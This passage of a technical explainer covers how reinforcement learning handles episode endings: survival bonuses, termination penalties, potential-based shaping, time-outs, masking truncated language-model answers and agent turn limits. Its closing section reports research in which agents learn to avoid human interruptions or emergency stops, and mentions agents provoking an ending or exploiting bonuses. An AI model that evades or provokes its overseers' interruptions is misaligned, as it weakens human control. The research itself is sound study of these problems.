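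The effect of a survival bonus also depends on how the policy controls the robot. Reda and colleagues had the policy choose target angles for the joints instead of the forces that move them. The robot could then stand by repeating one fixed set of angles, which made it more likely to get stuck standing still and collecting the bonus. The walker had the most trouble, and the researchers got it past this stage by first training it from a wider range of starting poses. A bonus that suits one type of control may therefore be too large for the same robot with another.

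### Ending the episode on failure

All these walkers' episodes end when they fall. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) studies this rule by plotting how a policy's score changes with its parameters. The simplest example is a pendulum that has to balance upright. The policy is a single number θ, and the motor applies a torque (turning force) equal to θ times the angle of lean. The step cost is the square of the angle plus the square of the torque.

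The best policy has θ ≈ −0.1, which pushes the pendulum gently back towards upright. The plot also has a local optimum near θ = 0, where the motor does almost nothing and the pendulum hangs down. Hämäläinen and colleagues compare this to a humanoid that rests on the ground to save effort.

They then ended the episode whenever the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees), so that it could no longer settle in the hanging position. This created a new local optimum at θ = 0.5, where the motor pushes the pendulum the way it is already leaning and drives it over the limit. A pendulum that hangs straight down receives a penalty of π², or about 9.9, on every step. With θ = 0.5, the penalty is at most about 5 on any step before the limit, and there is no further penalty once the episode ends.

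Adding a survival bonus removed the local optima, and so did replacing each cost $x$ with a reward of $e^{-x}$, which lies between 0 and 1. This agrees with Martin and colleagues' result that an agent with non-negative rewards has no reason to try to end the episode.

The conversion works best with the rule that ends failed episodes. A pendulum that hangs down with its motor off gets almost nothing for its angle but a full point, half the maximum, for using no effort. It can collect this reward on every step until the episode ends, so ending the episode at the limit takes that reward away. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest the combination as a default because it doesn't require a bonus or penalty of exactly the right size.

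They also tested the rule on a simulated humanoid, ending the episode when any body part other than the feet touched the ground. Local optima again disappeared from the plots, for both planned sequences of movements and neural-network policies. These plots are two-dimensional slices through spaces with hundreds to millions of dimensions, so they may miss some local optima. The finding that costs create a new local optimum comes from the pendulum alone.

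Converting costs to rewards can also slow learning. In one test, an algorithm searching for the pendulum's best sequence of movements made less progress with converted rewards than with the original costs. This may be partly because the conversion shrinks the differences between bad outcomes. Costs of 4 and 9 become rewards of 0.018 and 0.0001, so a large improvement in a poor policy hardly changes its score.

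### Charging for failure

A designer who wants to keep the costs can add a *termination penalty*, a charge that the agent pays only when it fails. In the notation used earlier, a goal is worth $G$, each step costs $k$, and the goal and the exit are $n_g$ and $n_e$ steps away. The penalty $P$ prevents quitting if

$$P > k\,(n_g - n_e) - G.$$

In the long corridor this gives 14 − 10 = 4. The required penalty depends on the robot's position, so a designer may prefer one that is large enough everywhere. If no step costs more than $k$ and the discount factor is γ, the worst possible future is worth $-k/(1-\gamma)$. A penalty of $k/(1-\gamma)$ therefore makes failing no better than any way of continuing. With $k = 1$ and γ = 0.99, this penalty is 100.

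A penalty of that size can discourage the robot from trying at all. Suppose moves are free, reaching the dock earns 10 and the robot has a 10% chance of falling on the way. Without discounting, an attempt is worth 9 − 0.1$P$, so the robot does best to stay where it is if the penalty $P$ is above 90. A step cost would give it a reason to move, but would also make quitting more attractive again. Practical algorithms may also learn worse under a large penalty, as two did with Wan and colleagues' Ant robot.

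The designer can also leave the reward alone and change the value that the learning algorithm assigns to the end of an episode. This value is usually zero, which is too high for a failure if all the rewards are negative. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, replaces the zero with a deliberately low estimate, so that ending always looks worse than an ordinary step from the same state. The estimate is lowered less if the agent's situation was hardly changing when the episode ended, which is typically true of a robot that runs out of time while walking steadily but not of one that is falling. The method might therefore penalise a robot too little for getting stuck, since its situation would also be steady.

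### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Most of these instruments can change which policy is best. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of reward shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a *potential* Φ, which is a guess at how promising the state is, and adds the following to the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

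If potentials rise towards the dock, the robot gets extra reward for moving closer and loses it if it moves away. Without discounting, a robot gains nothing by pacing back and forth, whereas a simple bonus for each move towards the dock would reward it on every second move.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the 1999 theorem that shaping of this form preserves the best policies of a discounted task. If the designer knows nothing else about the task, no other added reward based on single moves is guaranteed to preserve them. The only exceptions are rescaling all rewards and, where the agent can't affect the episode's length, adding the same constant to each reward.

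The proof adds up the shaping over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] \;=\; \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The terms in between cancel because each step adds a discounted potential that the next step subtracts. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, discounting shrinks the other term to zero, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

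When an episode ends, however, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that the agent can influence where it ends up, so this term can favour one policy over another. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the agent's next move normally cancels the potential added for reaching a state, but no move follows the last state. Marek Grześ (2017) solves this by setting the potential to zero in every state where an episode ends.

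The imagined absorbing state helps explain why the original theorem didn't have this problem. If shaping continued there forever, each further step would add $\gamma\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_T)$. With γ below 1, the discounted sum of these amounts would be $-\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which exactly cancels the leftover term. A real training program stops adding shaping rewards when the episode ends, so the leftover term remains.

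Suppose there is no discounting, the starting state has a potential of 0, reaching the goal gives a reward of 3 and taking the exit gives 0. The designer sets the goal's potential to 0 but gives the exit a potential of 5 because it is close to the goal, forgetting that the exit is also a terminal state and needs a potential of 0. The goal now returns 3 + 0 = 3 and the exit returns 0 + 5 = 5, so exiting becomes the better choice. Setting the exit's potential to 0 restores the original returns of 3 and 0.

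### What a zero potential leaves in place

Setting the potential to zero at every ending preserves the best policy, even if that policy is to quit. If each cell's potential in the long corridor is minus its distance from the dock, the start has a potential of −15. With a potential of 0 at both endings, the return is −1 + 15 = 14 for the stairwell and −5 + 15 = 10 for the dock. The stairwell's return is still four points higher, as it was before shaping.

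If the designer forgets the rule and leaves the stairwell's potential at −16, going to the stairwell gives a return of −2 and the robot goes to the dock. The leftover potential acts as a termination penalty of 16. This corrects the robot's choice in the corridor, but only by accident, and a positive leftover potential would have rewarded quitting.

Correct shaping can also make quitting easier to learn. Suppose the dock is worth 20, so that docking is the best policy. With the same potentials, set to zero at both endings, the stairwell returns 14 and the dock returns 20. But the robot gets all 14 points on the single move into the stairwell, while each of the first 14 moves towards the dock earns nothing. It may learn to fall long before it discovers the dock.

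Adding 16 to the potential of every cell except the two endings removes the misleading reward for falling. Falling then brings −2 immediately and docking returns 4, so docking is still six points better.

The choice of potentials can affect learning without changing the best policy. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) argues that when shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, its observed benefits come from the agent's initial value estimates. Shaping makes these estimates too high or too low relative to the new rewards, which encourages the agent to explore some states and avoid others.

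Setting the potential to zero at every ending has another drawback. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that if only the goal gives a reward, every episode that misses it has the same shaped return, however close the agent came. The paper's method keeps the potentials at the endings, so it loses the guarantee that comes with setting them to zero. The drawback is greatest for algorithms that score only whole attempts. In GRPO, for example, undiscounted shaping with zero potentials at the endings would add the same amount to every attempt at a prompt, and subtracting the group's mean would remove it.

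Alternatively, the designer can phase the shaping out. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, that gradually reduces the added reward during training until only the task's own reward remains. This lets the agent use hints that don't fit the potential formula, although an agent that learned early in training to quit may be slow to change.

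### Making stopping worth exactly zero

Potentials can also simplify the decision to stop. In the measuring tasks of Russo and colleagues, each measurement gives a reward of −1, and stopping gives a reward of λ times $r_t$, where $r_t$ is the probability that the agent's best answer is right, given what it has seen so far, and λ sets the weight on accuracy. *ICMAPE* (2026), which deals with similar tasks for several agents, keeps a separate stop action with this kind of reward. An agent trained this way must learn the value of stopping as well as the value of each possible measurement.

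Russo and colleagues show that an ideal agent doesn't need to learn the value of stopping. They pay for each gain in confidence as soon as it occurs, so the reward for a measurement becomes

$$-1 + \lambda\,(r_{t+1} - r_t).$$

If the agent stops at time $\tau$, its rewards from time $t$ onward add up to $\lambda r_\tau - \lambda r_t - (\tau - t)$. The agent can no longer change $r_t$, so the best policy is the same as before. An agent that stops immediately receives nothing more, so stopping is always worth zero, and the agent should take another measurement only if continuing is worth more than that.

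This is potential-based shaping without discounting, where the potential is $\lambda r_t$ before stopping and zero afterward. The agent receives a reward of $\lambda r_t$ for stopping, but the potential falls by the same amount, so the two cancel.

Suppose λ is 20 and the agent is 60% sure of its answer. A measurement expected to raise its confidence to 70% is worth −1 + 20 × 0.1 = 1, so the agent should take it. A measurement expected to raise it only to 63% is worth −0.4, so the agent should stop unless later measurements would more than make up the loss.

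The proof assumes the agent knows the correct probabilities, but a trained agent has only estimates of them. The system Russo and colleagues tested still learns a separate value for stopping, so its results on the copper task don't show how well the simpler rule would work in practice.

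## What goes wrong when running out of time is treated as failure?

Suppose a walking robot earns one point for every step, and its trainer stops each episode after 50 steps so that it can practise from a new starting position. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of walking for ever is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. At step 50 the robot is still upright and able to continue, so the value of its state is still 100. If the software logs the time-out as a fall, the learning algorithm counts all reward after step 50 as zero and learns too low a value for states in which the robot is walking well.

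Algorithms that estimate values move the estimate for each state towards a *learning target*, which they compute from the next reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, by Fabio Pardo and colleagues, gives the target for a task with no time limit of its own:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a true termination} \\ r + \gamma \hat{V}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a truncation} \end{cases}$$

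Here $\hat{V}(s')$ is the current estimate of the next state's value. At step 50 the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but treating the timeout as a fall makes it 1. The same stride can occur at step 10, where its target is 100, so the algorithm gets contradictory targets for one state and its estimate settles between them.

The estimate falls further than a simple average would suggest, because each estimate also feeds into the targets for earlier states. If every stride looks the same to the robot and the limit is $T$ steps, one stride in $T$ is the last. The estimate then settles where

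$$\hat{V} = 1 + \gamma\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{T}\right)\hat{V}, \quad\text{so}\quad \hat{V} = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma(1 - 1/T)}.$$

| Step limit | Estimated value of walking (true value 100) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91 |
| 300 | 75 |
| 200 | 67 |
| 50 | 34 |
| 10 | 9 |

Treating timeouts as failures has the same effect as lowering the discount factor. With a limit of 50 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 effectively becomes about 0.97. This can make a robot give up when it should continue. If walking is worth 100 points and diving forward onto the floor earns 40, the robot should keep walking. But if its log wrongly labels timeouts as failures, it estimates that walking is worth only 34 points, so it dives.

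If the robot loses a point per step, the error makes continuing look better than it is. For a robot that is lost forever, the true value of continuing is −100, but with mislabelled time-outs at 50 steps, the robot estimates it at −34. It would then refuse to take a 50-point penalty to stop, even though stopping would halve its loss.

### When the limit belongs to the task

Bootstrapping at the time limit is correct only if the limit is there for convenience in training. In some tasks the limit is part of the task itself. A chess player who runs out of time loses the game, and a delivery that arrives after the deadline may earn nothing. No reward follows the limit in such tasks, so the correct target there is $r$ alone. A designer can usually tell which kind of limit it is by asking whether anyone would want the agent to continue past it.

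An agent with a real deadline also needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues make the remaining time part of the state, so that the same position can have one value with ten steps left and another with two. (If the limit never changes, elapsed time is enough.) They illustrate this with a car stuck in a slow queue. On each step the driver can stay in the queue, which has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one slot, or overtake, which has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a crash. The only reward is one point for reaching the exit.

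With one slot to go and one step left, the driver should overtake, because that succeeds 80% of the time and waiting succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps left, waiting first and then overtaking if needed succeeds 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of the time, while overtaking at once succeeds 88% of the time, even with a second try after a failure that isn't a crash. A driver who can't see the clock has to choose the same action in both cases. In the experiment, an agent that could see the clock learned to time its risks well, while agents that couldn't learned worse habits, which varied with the random start of training.

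### Three agents, two goals and three steps

Pardo and colleagues compared treatments of the time limit by training three agents on a small grid. The grid has a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. An agent loses one point for each move and none for staying put. Each episode starts in a random cell and lasts at most three steps. The agents learned through Q-learning, using a table of values for every cell and action.

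The standard agent treated time-outs as terminations and did not observe the remaining time. It learned to head for the nearest goal, even from cells more than three steps away. Its value estimates were correct in the cells beside the goals, at 49 and 19. Elsewhere, one step in three was the last of the episode, so only two in three update targets included the value of the next cell. The paper's formula for this mixture gives values of 31.3 at two moves from the larger goal, 19.7 at three and 12.0 at four.

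The last of these estimates, the standard agent's 12.0 for a cell four moves from the goal, is wrong whichever task the designer had in mind. If the three-step limit is part of the task, the agent can't reach the goal from that cell, so the value is 0 and the agent should stay put, but the estimate of 12.0 led it to set out. If the limit is only a training device, the cell is worth about 44.6, so the estimate is too low.

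The agent that knew the remaining time kept a separate table for each time step. It went to the closest goal if it had time to reach it and otherwise stayed still. The third agent bootstrapped at the limit and learned to head for the 50-point goal, which is the best policy without a limit. No episode covered more than three moves, but routes from different episodes overlapped, so values could spread further. A cell three moves from the goal gained a value, then a cell six moves away gained one from that, and so on.

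This only works if training covers the whole route. If every episode had started in the same cell, the agent would never have seen a cell more than three moves away and would have had nothing reliable to bootstrap from. The paper therefore recommends varied starting states when episodes are short.

### Walking past the limit

The same paper tested both remedies on simulated robots, using the PPO algorithm and ten training runs per setting. On 19 control tasks with real time limits, mostly 1,000 steps, it compared PPO with and without the remaining time as an input. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two versions often learned equally fast at first, but the one without the time input later levelled off, for example on Walker2d and Humanoid. As the robots improve, they survive to the time limit more often, so the contradictory targets become more common. Without discounting, PPO often failed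 drastically unless it had the time input.

The choice of task affected what a one-legged robot called Hopper learned. When it had a limit of 300 steps and could see how much time was left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. That policy suits a 300-step race but not a robot that should keep hopping. One version that couldn't see the time left and was trained without discounting learned to stand still and collect its survival bonus.

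To train robots that keep going, Pardo and colleagues bootstrapped at the time limit instead. Hopper trained on episodes of only 200 or 300 steps (the paper gives both figures) and learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In another task, an agent controlled a ball that pushed a cube to a series of targets. It trained in 50-step episodes, usually long enough to reach one target, and in 1,000-step tests it reached far more targets than an agent trained without this bootstrapping.

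Mislabelled time-outs also make old data misleading. Many algorithms keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that they keep learning from. An earlier study had found that a large buffer made learning much worse in a grid with a penalty of one point per step and a 200-step limit. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result, but when they bootstrapped at the time-outs, the size of the buffer had almost no effect. Early in training, an agent times out in many places where a better agent never would, and a large buffer preserves these false endings.

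### A large study that found no difference

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots while varying over 50 design choices. One choice was how to handle episodes cut off by a step limit. The software either treated the last step as a normal termination or used the current value estimate as that step's target and set the step's advantage to zero, so that it contributed nothing to the policy update. This choice made no visible difference to performance.

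The researchers attributed this to the 1,000-step limit, which they considered quite long, and concluded that long limits need no special treatment. The formula above supports this conclusion for a discount factor of 0.99, since a 1,000-step limit lowers the estimated value of walking by only 9%, whereas a 50-step limit lowers it by two thirds.

The tests also differed. Andrychowicz and colleagues scored policies on ordinary episodes and averaged the scores over one or two million steps of training. A policy gained nothing from being able to walk past the time limit, and the average included early training, when the robot would often fall before reaching it. Pardo and colleagues let Hopper and Walker2d run for up to a million steps in their tests of bootstrapping, so a policy that worked only for the length of a training episode scored badly. The null result is good evidence that the distinction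 matters little when limits are long and tests are as long as training episodes, but it doesn't show the same for shorter limits.

### Hiding the real endings

The opposite error is to miss a true termination and keep bootstrapping past it. *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tested this with Catch, a game in which the player moves a paddle to catch a ball falling down a small grid. One version sent the learning algorithm a signal when each game ended, while another withheld the signal but still reset the game in the same way. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play, and each result comes from 18 training runs.

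| Algorithm | Ending shown | Ending hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.996 | 0.0007 |
| PPO | 0.985 | 0.738 |
| DQN | 0.928 | 0.932 |
| Disco103 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Of A2C, PPO, DQN and Disco103, only A2C collapsed completely. A2C and PPO train a policy alongside a value estimate. DQN learns the values of actions and stores its experience in a replay buffer. Disco103 is a learning rule that an automated search discovered.

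Hiding the signal doesn't change the best policy, since a new game starts whatever the player does, but it makes the values harder to learn. Within one game, the return is 1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. If the algorithm runs the games together, it has to estimate the rewards of hundreds of future steps. With A2C's discount factor of 0.997 and an assumed seven steps per game, random play is then worth about −36 and perfect play about 48, while a catch instead of a miss still adds only two points. This resembles the constant offset that Naik and colleagues remove with reward centering. It is a plausible cause of A2C's failure, though the experiment doesn't isolate it.

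Luo then added artificial end signals at fixed intervals, with the real ones still hidden. A signal every seven steps gave A2C the same score as the real signal, presumably because it coincided with the real endings. A signal every 29 steps also restored the score, to 0.992, although A2C took about three times as long to reach the study's performance threshold. With a signal every 100 steps, A2C again learned nothing.

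The 29-step result is surprising because most of those artificial end signals came in the middle of a game. The algorithms in this study collected experience in batches of 29 steps, so the signal probably fell at the end of each batch and stopped A2C from adding an estimate of all later games. With a signal every 100 steps, most batches would have contained none. If this is right, A2C needed some limit on how far ahead its estimates reached, but that limit didn't have to fall at the end of a game.

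The collapse may be specific to Catch and to these settings. On a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, hiding the endings lowered the four algorithms' reward rates by about 3% to 9%, with A2C again showing the largest drop.

### When a language model runs out of tokens

The same problem arises when language models are trained on hard maths questions. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before its final answer, and the training software cuts it off at a maximum length. The truncated text contains no final answer, so the answer-checking program marks it wrong, even if the reasoning was sound and nearly finished.

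Suppose a model trained with GRPO receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Of its four attempts at a question, two are correct, one is wrong and one is truncated. The mean reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the truncated attempt has an advantage of −1. Training then makes every token in that attempt less likely, including those in correct steps.

GRPO has no value function, so it can't bootstrap at the cut-off. Trainers can instead *mask* the truncated attempt by leaving its tokens out of the update, so the model learns neither to repeat them nor to avoid them. Masking avoids wrongly labelling the attempt a failure, but it also discards the attempt, whereas bootstrapping keeps the rewards already earned and estimates the rest.

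How masking is done also affects the other attempts' advantages. If the group's mean still includes the truncated attempt's reward of −1, the remaining advantages are 1, 1 and −1. If the mean excludes it, they become 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, which pushes the wrong answer down more strongly.

*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on a training system for language models, popularised this approach as *overlong filtering*. It trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), averaging over 32 attempts. Plain GRPO with a penalty for truncated answers scored 30%. Masking those answers raised the score to 36%, a gain of about two of the year's 30 questions, and made training more stable.

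### A penalty that grows with length

Masking removes the false penalty, but it also means that the model pays nothing for writing too much. *DAPO* therefore adds a graded penalty, called *soft overlong punishment*, to the reward for correctness. For an answer $y$ with $|y|$ tokens, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[6pt] -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

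The penalty grows over the last $L_{\text{cache}}$ tokens before the hard limit, $L_{\max}$. *DAPO* set $L_{\max}$ to 20,480 tokens and $L_{\text{cache}}$ to 4,096, so the penalty starts after 16,384 tokens. An answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point, and one that reaches the limit loses a whole point.

Before the penalty, a correct answer receives 1 and a wrong one −1. A long correct answer still receives at least 0 after the penalty, which is more than a wrong answer of any length. But a short wrong answer receives −1, while a long one can receive as little as −2. The penalty therefore works like a step cost that applies only to the last 4,096 tokens, and it can favour giving up.

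Suppose the model has written 16,384 tokens and could stop now with an answer that is certainly wrong, for a reward of −1. If it writes another 2,048 tokens and then has a probability $p$ of being right, it can expect

$$0.5p - 1.5(1 - p) = 2p - 1.5.$$

Continuing is better only if $p$, the chance of success, is above 25%, or above 50% if the model needs its full allowance. Without the length penalty, any chance of success would justify continuing. The penalty suits a model that has to be economical, but a designer who wants persistence on hard questions should expect it to prevent some late successes.

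Adding the penalty raised *DAPO*'s score from 38% to 41%. The developers had already added masking and one other technique, and the gain might have been larger or smaller without those changes.

### Why studies of masking disagree

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared masking with a negative reward at four stages of training a seven-billion-parameter model, as the maximum length rose from 8K to 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. Both versions of each stage started from the same model. Masking clearly helped at 8K and helped less at 16K. At 24K the two versions were nearly equal, and at 32K the negative reward worked better.

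They attribute the trend to the amount of noise. At the start of training, about 30% of the answers exceeded the 8K limit, so a penalty would have applied to many that were merely long. This noise diminished as the limit rose. That explains why masking stopped helping, but not why it made the model worse at 32K, because removing a little harmless noise wouldn't do that.

One likely reason is that the 32K limit had become part of the task, since Liu and colleagues tested their models with a maximum of 32K tokens. During the 8K stage, an answer that needed 12K tokens failed in training but would have fit within the test limit, so masking it was appropriate. During the 32K stage, an answer that ran over the limit would have failed the test too, so masking it removed a penalty that was correct.

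The researchers also tested the two final models with a limit of 64K tokens, which makes it possible to check this explanation:

| Test | Masked, 32K limit | Penalised, 32K limit | Masked, 64K limit | Penalised, 64K limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

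The numbers are percentages of correct answers, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. With the higher limit, the penalised model's lead halved on AIME 2024 and fell from 1.2 points to 0.3 on AIME 2025. This suggests the masked model had been losing marks on answers that ran past 32K. The lead also shrank on one version of LiveCodeBench but not on the other, so answer length can't explain the whole lead.

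These differences are small. Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, so chance alone could produce a gap of 1.2 points between two models. The penalised model led in all eight comparisons, which makes a real advantage more likely, but all eight comparisons come from the same pair of trained models.

Skywork-OR1 (2025), which also trained reasoning models, seems to contradict the result at 8K. It found no clear benefit from masking, even though about 40% of its answers were truncated at the start of training, more than in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The share of truncated answers therefore can't be the whole explanation. The two projects started from different models, and their answers may have run too long for different reasons. Masking helps most when the model was reasoning well and needed more tokens. If it was repeating itself or had lost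 track of the problem, a penalty is a useful training signal.

Progress is also hard to measure during an 8K stage. Liu and colleagues' model first got worse, then recovered to roughly its original level. The stage still seemed necessary, because skipping straight to 16K led to worse results later. They suspect that the model was learning to compress its reasoning, which would help once it had more space. As Liu and colleagues point out, Skywork-OR1's finding covers only the 8K stage, so it leaves open whether masking would have helped later.

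*Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a comparison of popular training techniques, fits the pattern in Liu and colleagues' results. It found masking useful with a limit of 8k tokens but of little use at 20k. A longer limit gives sound answers time to finish, so any answers that still reach it are more likely to be stuck.

Masking unfinished attempts still leaves some pressure to be brief. Training reinforces correct finished answers, which all fit within the limit, so longer attempts become less likely. This pressure exists only when some finished answers are correct. If every attempt at a question runs over the limit, masking leaves nothing to learn from, and a flat penalty doesn't help GRPO either, because identical rewards give every attempt an advantage of zero.

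### Raising the limit during training

Liu and colleagues' stages reduce the conflict between short training runs and long tasks. A short token limit saves computing time while the model learns to give compact answers to relatively easy questions. Later stages use harder questions and allow more tokens. In the 16K and 24K stages, answers grew longer and accuracy rose substantially.

A changing limit brings back the problem that the agent can't observe how much time it has left. A language model can in principle tell how much it has written, since the text is in its context. Under a constant limit, this also tells it how much room remains. When the limit rises from 8K to 16K tokens, a model that learned to wrap up at 7K has to unlearn the habit, unless its prompt states the new limit.

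*KLong* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that carry out very long tasks, gradually lengthening the timeout on the whole run during training. Allowing long runs from the start would waste most of them on a weak agent, and keeping the timeout short would make some tasks impossible to finish. If the agent also gets more training and harder tasks as the timeout grows, as Liu and colleagues' model did, it is hard to attribute the schedule's success to the timeouts alone.

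### Agents that run out of turns

A timed-out agent is harder to judge than a truncated maths answer. It may have been one search away from the answer, waiting for a slow tool or repeating a failed query. The results from maths may therefore not carry over to agents, and direct comparisons of masking and penalising timed-out runs are hard to find, even among papers from 2026. Recent systems for training research agents handle timeouts in other ways.

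*Long-MDR* (2026) trains agents that gather information from text and images. It penalises idling, getting stuck in loops and reaching the turn limit only in unsuccessful runs, so an agent that needs a long investigation to find the right answer loses no reward for its length. Repeated searches, however, reduce the reward even in successful runs. The system also raises any negative total to zero, so a penalty for reaching the turn limit can at most cancel the other credit a failed run has earned. This limits the incentive to quit early, although an agent that expects to fail can still protect its partial credit by stopping before the limit.

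*LexiHorizon* (2026) resets a search agent's attempt if the agent has written more than a set amount without giving a final answer, up to a maximum number of resets per run. The paper argues that continuing an unproductive search uses up the remaining budget and can commit the agent more deeply to a wrong idea. The problem is worst when the agent can't tell from a failed search whether the idea was wrong or the query was badly worded.

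Vasan and colleagues' robot arm worked similarly: a time-out moved the arm to a new position, but the episode continued and kept accumulating negative reward. In both cases, the trainer doesn't have to score an unfinished attempt, because the attempt isn't over. But resets are limited, so they only postpone the decision. An agent that has used them all can still run out of budget without an answer, and the trainer must then choose again between a penalty and a mask.

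## What does an agent learn from being interrupted?

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside in the rain, a person switches it off and carries it in, so it earns nothing for the trip. If we ignore the time the robot takes to go out, carrying boxes earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, even though its owner set a higher reward for carrying because the outdoor work matters more.

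An interrupted robot loses the rewards that would have followed, and that loss is enough to change what it learns, even without a penalty. An agent that expected to lose points by continuing would have a reason to provoke an interruption, as it would with any other ending.

### Emergency stops without a penalty

An experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* separates this effect from any penalty. A simulated lunar lander starts with a policy that imperfectly imitates an expert. During training, a simulated expert presses an emergency stop whenever the lander's action is worse than the best one by more than a set margin. The training algorithm does not receive the task's own reward. It normally subtracts a point for each stop, and rewards the policy for staying close to its starting version and for varying its actions.

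In one set of training runs, the researchers set the penalty for a stop to zero but recorded each stop as a termination. The lander learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed, although without a penalty it should have kept its starting policy. It could lose only the rewards that the algorithm itself adds, so losing those must have been enough to change the policy.

The remedy changes the learning target for the *critic*, the part of the algorithm that estimates values. Let $e$ be 1 if the expert stops the lander on this step and 0 otherwise. When the expert stops the lander, the target changes from

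$$-e \quad\text{to}\quad -e + \gamma V(s').$$

Here the stop counts as a truncation, since the lander could have kept flying. Suppose the next state is worth 50, γ is 0.99, and the designer penalises a stop by one point. With the termination label, the target is −1 after a stop and 49.5 without one, a difference of 50.5. With the truncation label, the targets are 48.5 and 49.5, so a stop lowers the target only by the one-point penalty.

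With stops recorded this way, the paper compares two training methods. RLIF only learns to avoid stops, while the paper's own method, RIFT, also keeps the policy close to its starting version. The table gives the share of successful landings when the expert is no longer present:

| How the expert behaved during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the lander immediately | 0.62 | 0.99 |
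| Stopped it 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Missed 99% of the steps that called for a stop | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Wrongly stopped about 90% of good runs | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Wrongly stopped about 99% of good runs | 0.59 | 0.61 |

RIFT was more robust to missed stops than to false ones. A missed stop only weakens the average penalty, but a false stop also cuts off the rest of the episode, so the policy gets less experience of landing.

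An agent can learn to avoid every stop without learning to do the task. In another test, the expert intervened only if the lander descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, much as the warehouse robot stayed indoors, but RIFT learned to land because its starting policy already contained information about landing. When RIFT was given a starting policy trained only to avoid stops, its success rate stayed at about 50%.

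All of these experts were simulated, and the zero-penalty experiment covers only the lunar lander. Human supervisors may be less consistent, although the results with late and missed stops suggest that RIFT can tolerate some inconsistency.

### A passenger who loses patience

Sometimes the agent should learn to expect interruptions. If a passenger ends a ride because the driving is uncomfortable, a driver who wants to finish future rides needs to know what caused the discomfort. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* calls this kind of problem a Termination Markov Decision Process. Each action has a cost that the agent can't see, and the observer ends the episode at step $h$ with probability

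$$\rho_h = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C_h-b)}}, \qquad C_h = \sum_{t=1}^{h} c(s_t,a_t).$$

$C_h$ is the total cost so far, and $b$ sets how patient the observer is. Suppose $b$ is 4 and the passenger dislikes the driver collecting coins from the road, so each coin adds 1 to the cost. The chance of an interruption at each step is about 2% with no coins, 12% after two and 50% after four. Costs can also be negative, so good driving can make up for earlier mistakes.

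The agent estimates the costs by looking for the values that make the observed endings most likely. Every step provides evidence, including steps when the passenger does nothing. If rides usually continue long after the driver collects a coin, the cost of a coin is probably low. The paper proves that the error in an estimated cost shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. Estimation is hardest when the observer almost always or almost never ends the episode, because one more mistake then hardly changes the outcome.

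The paper's practical algorithm, TermPG, includes the estimated running total of costs in the policy's state, because the same position on the road is riskier with an irritated passenger. It trains three networks to estimate costs and uses the lowest estimate, which encourages the agent to try actions it knows little about. It also assumes that the passenger forgets mistakes after a certain number of decisions, 30 in the driving experiments.

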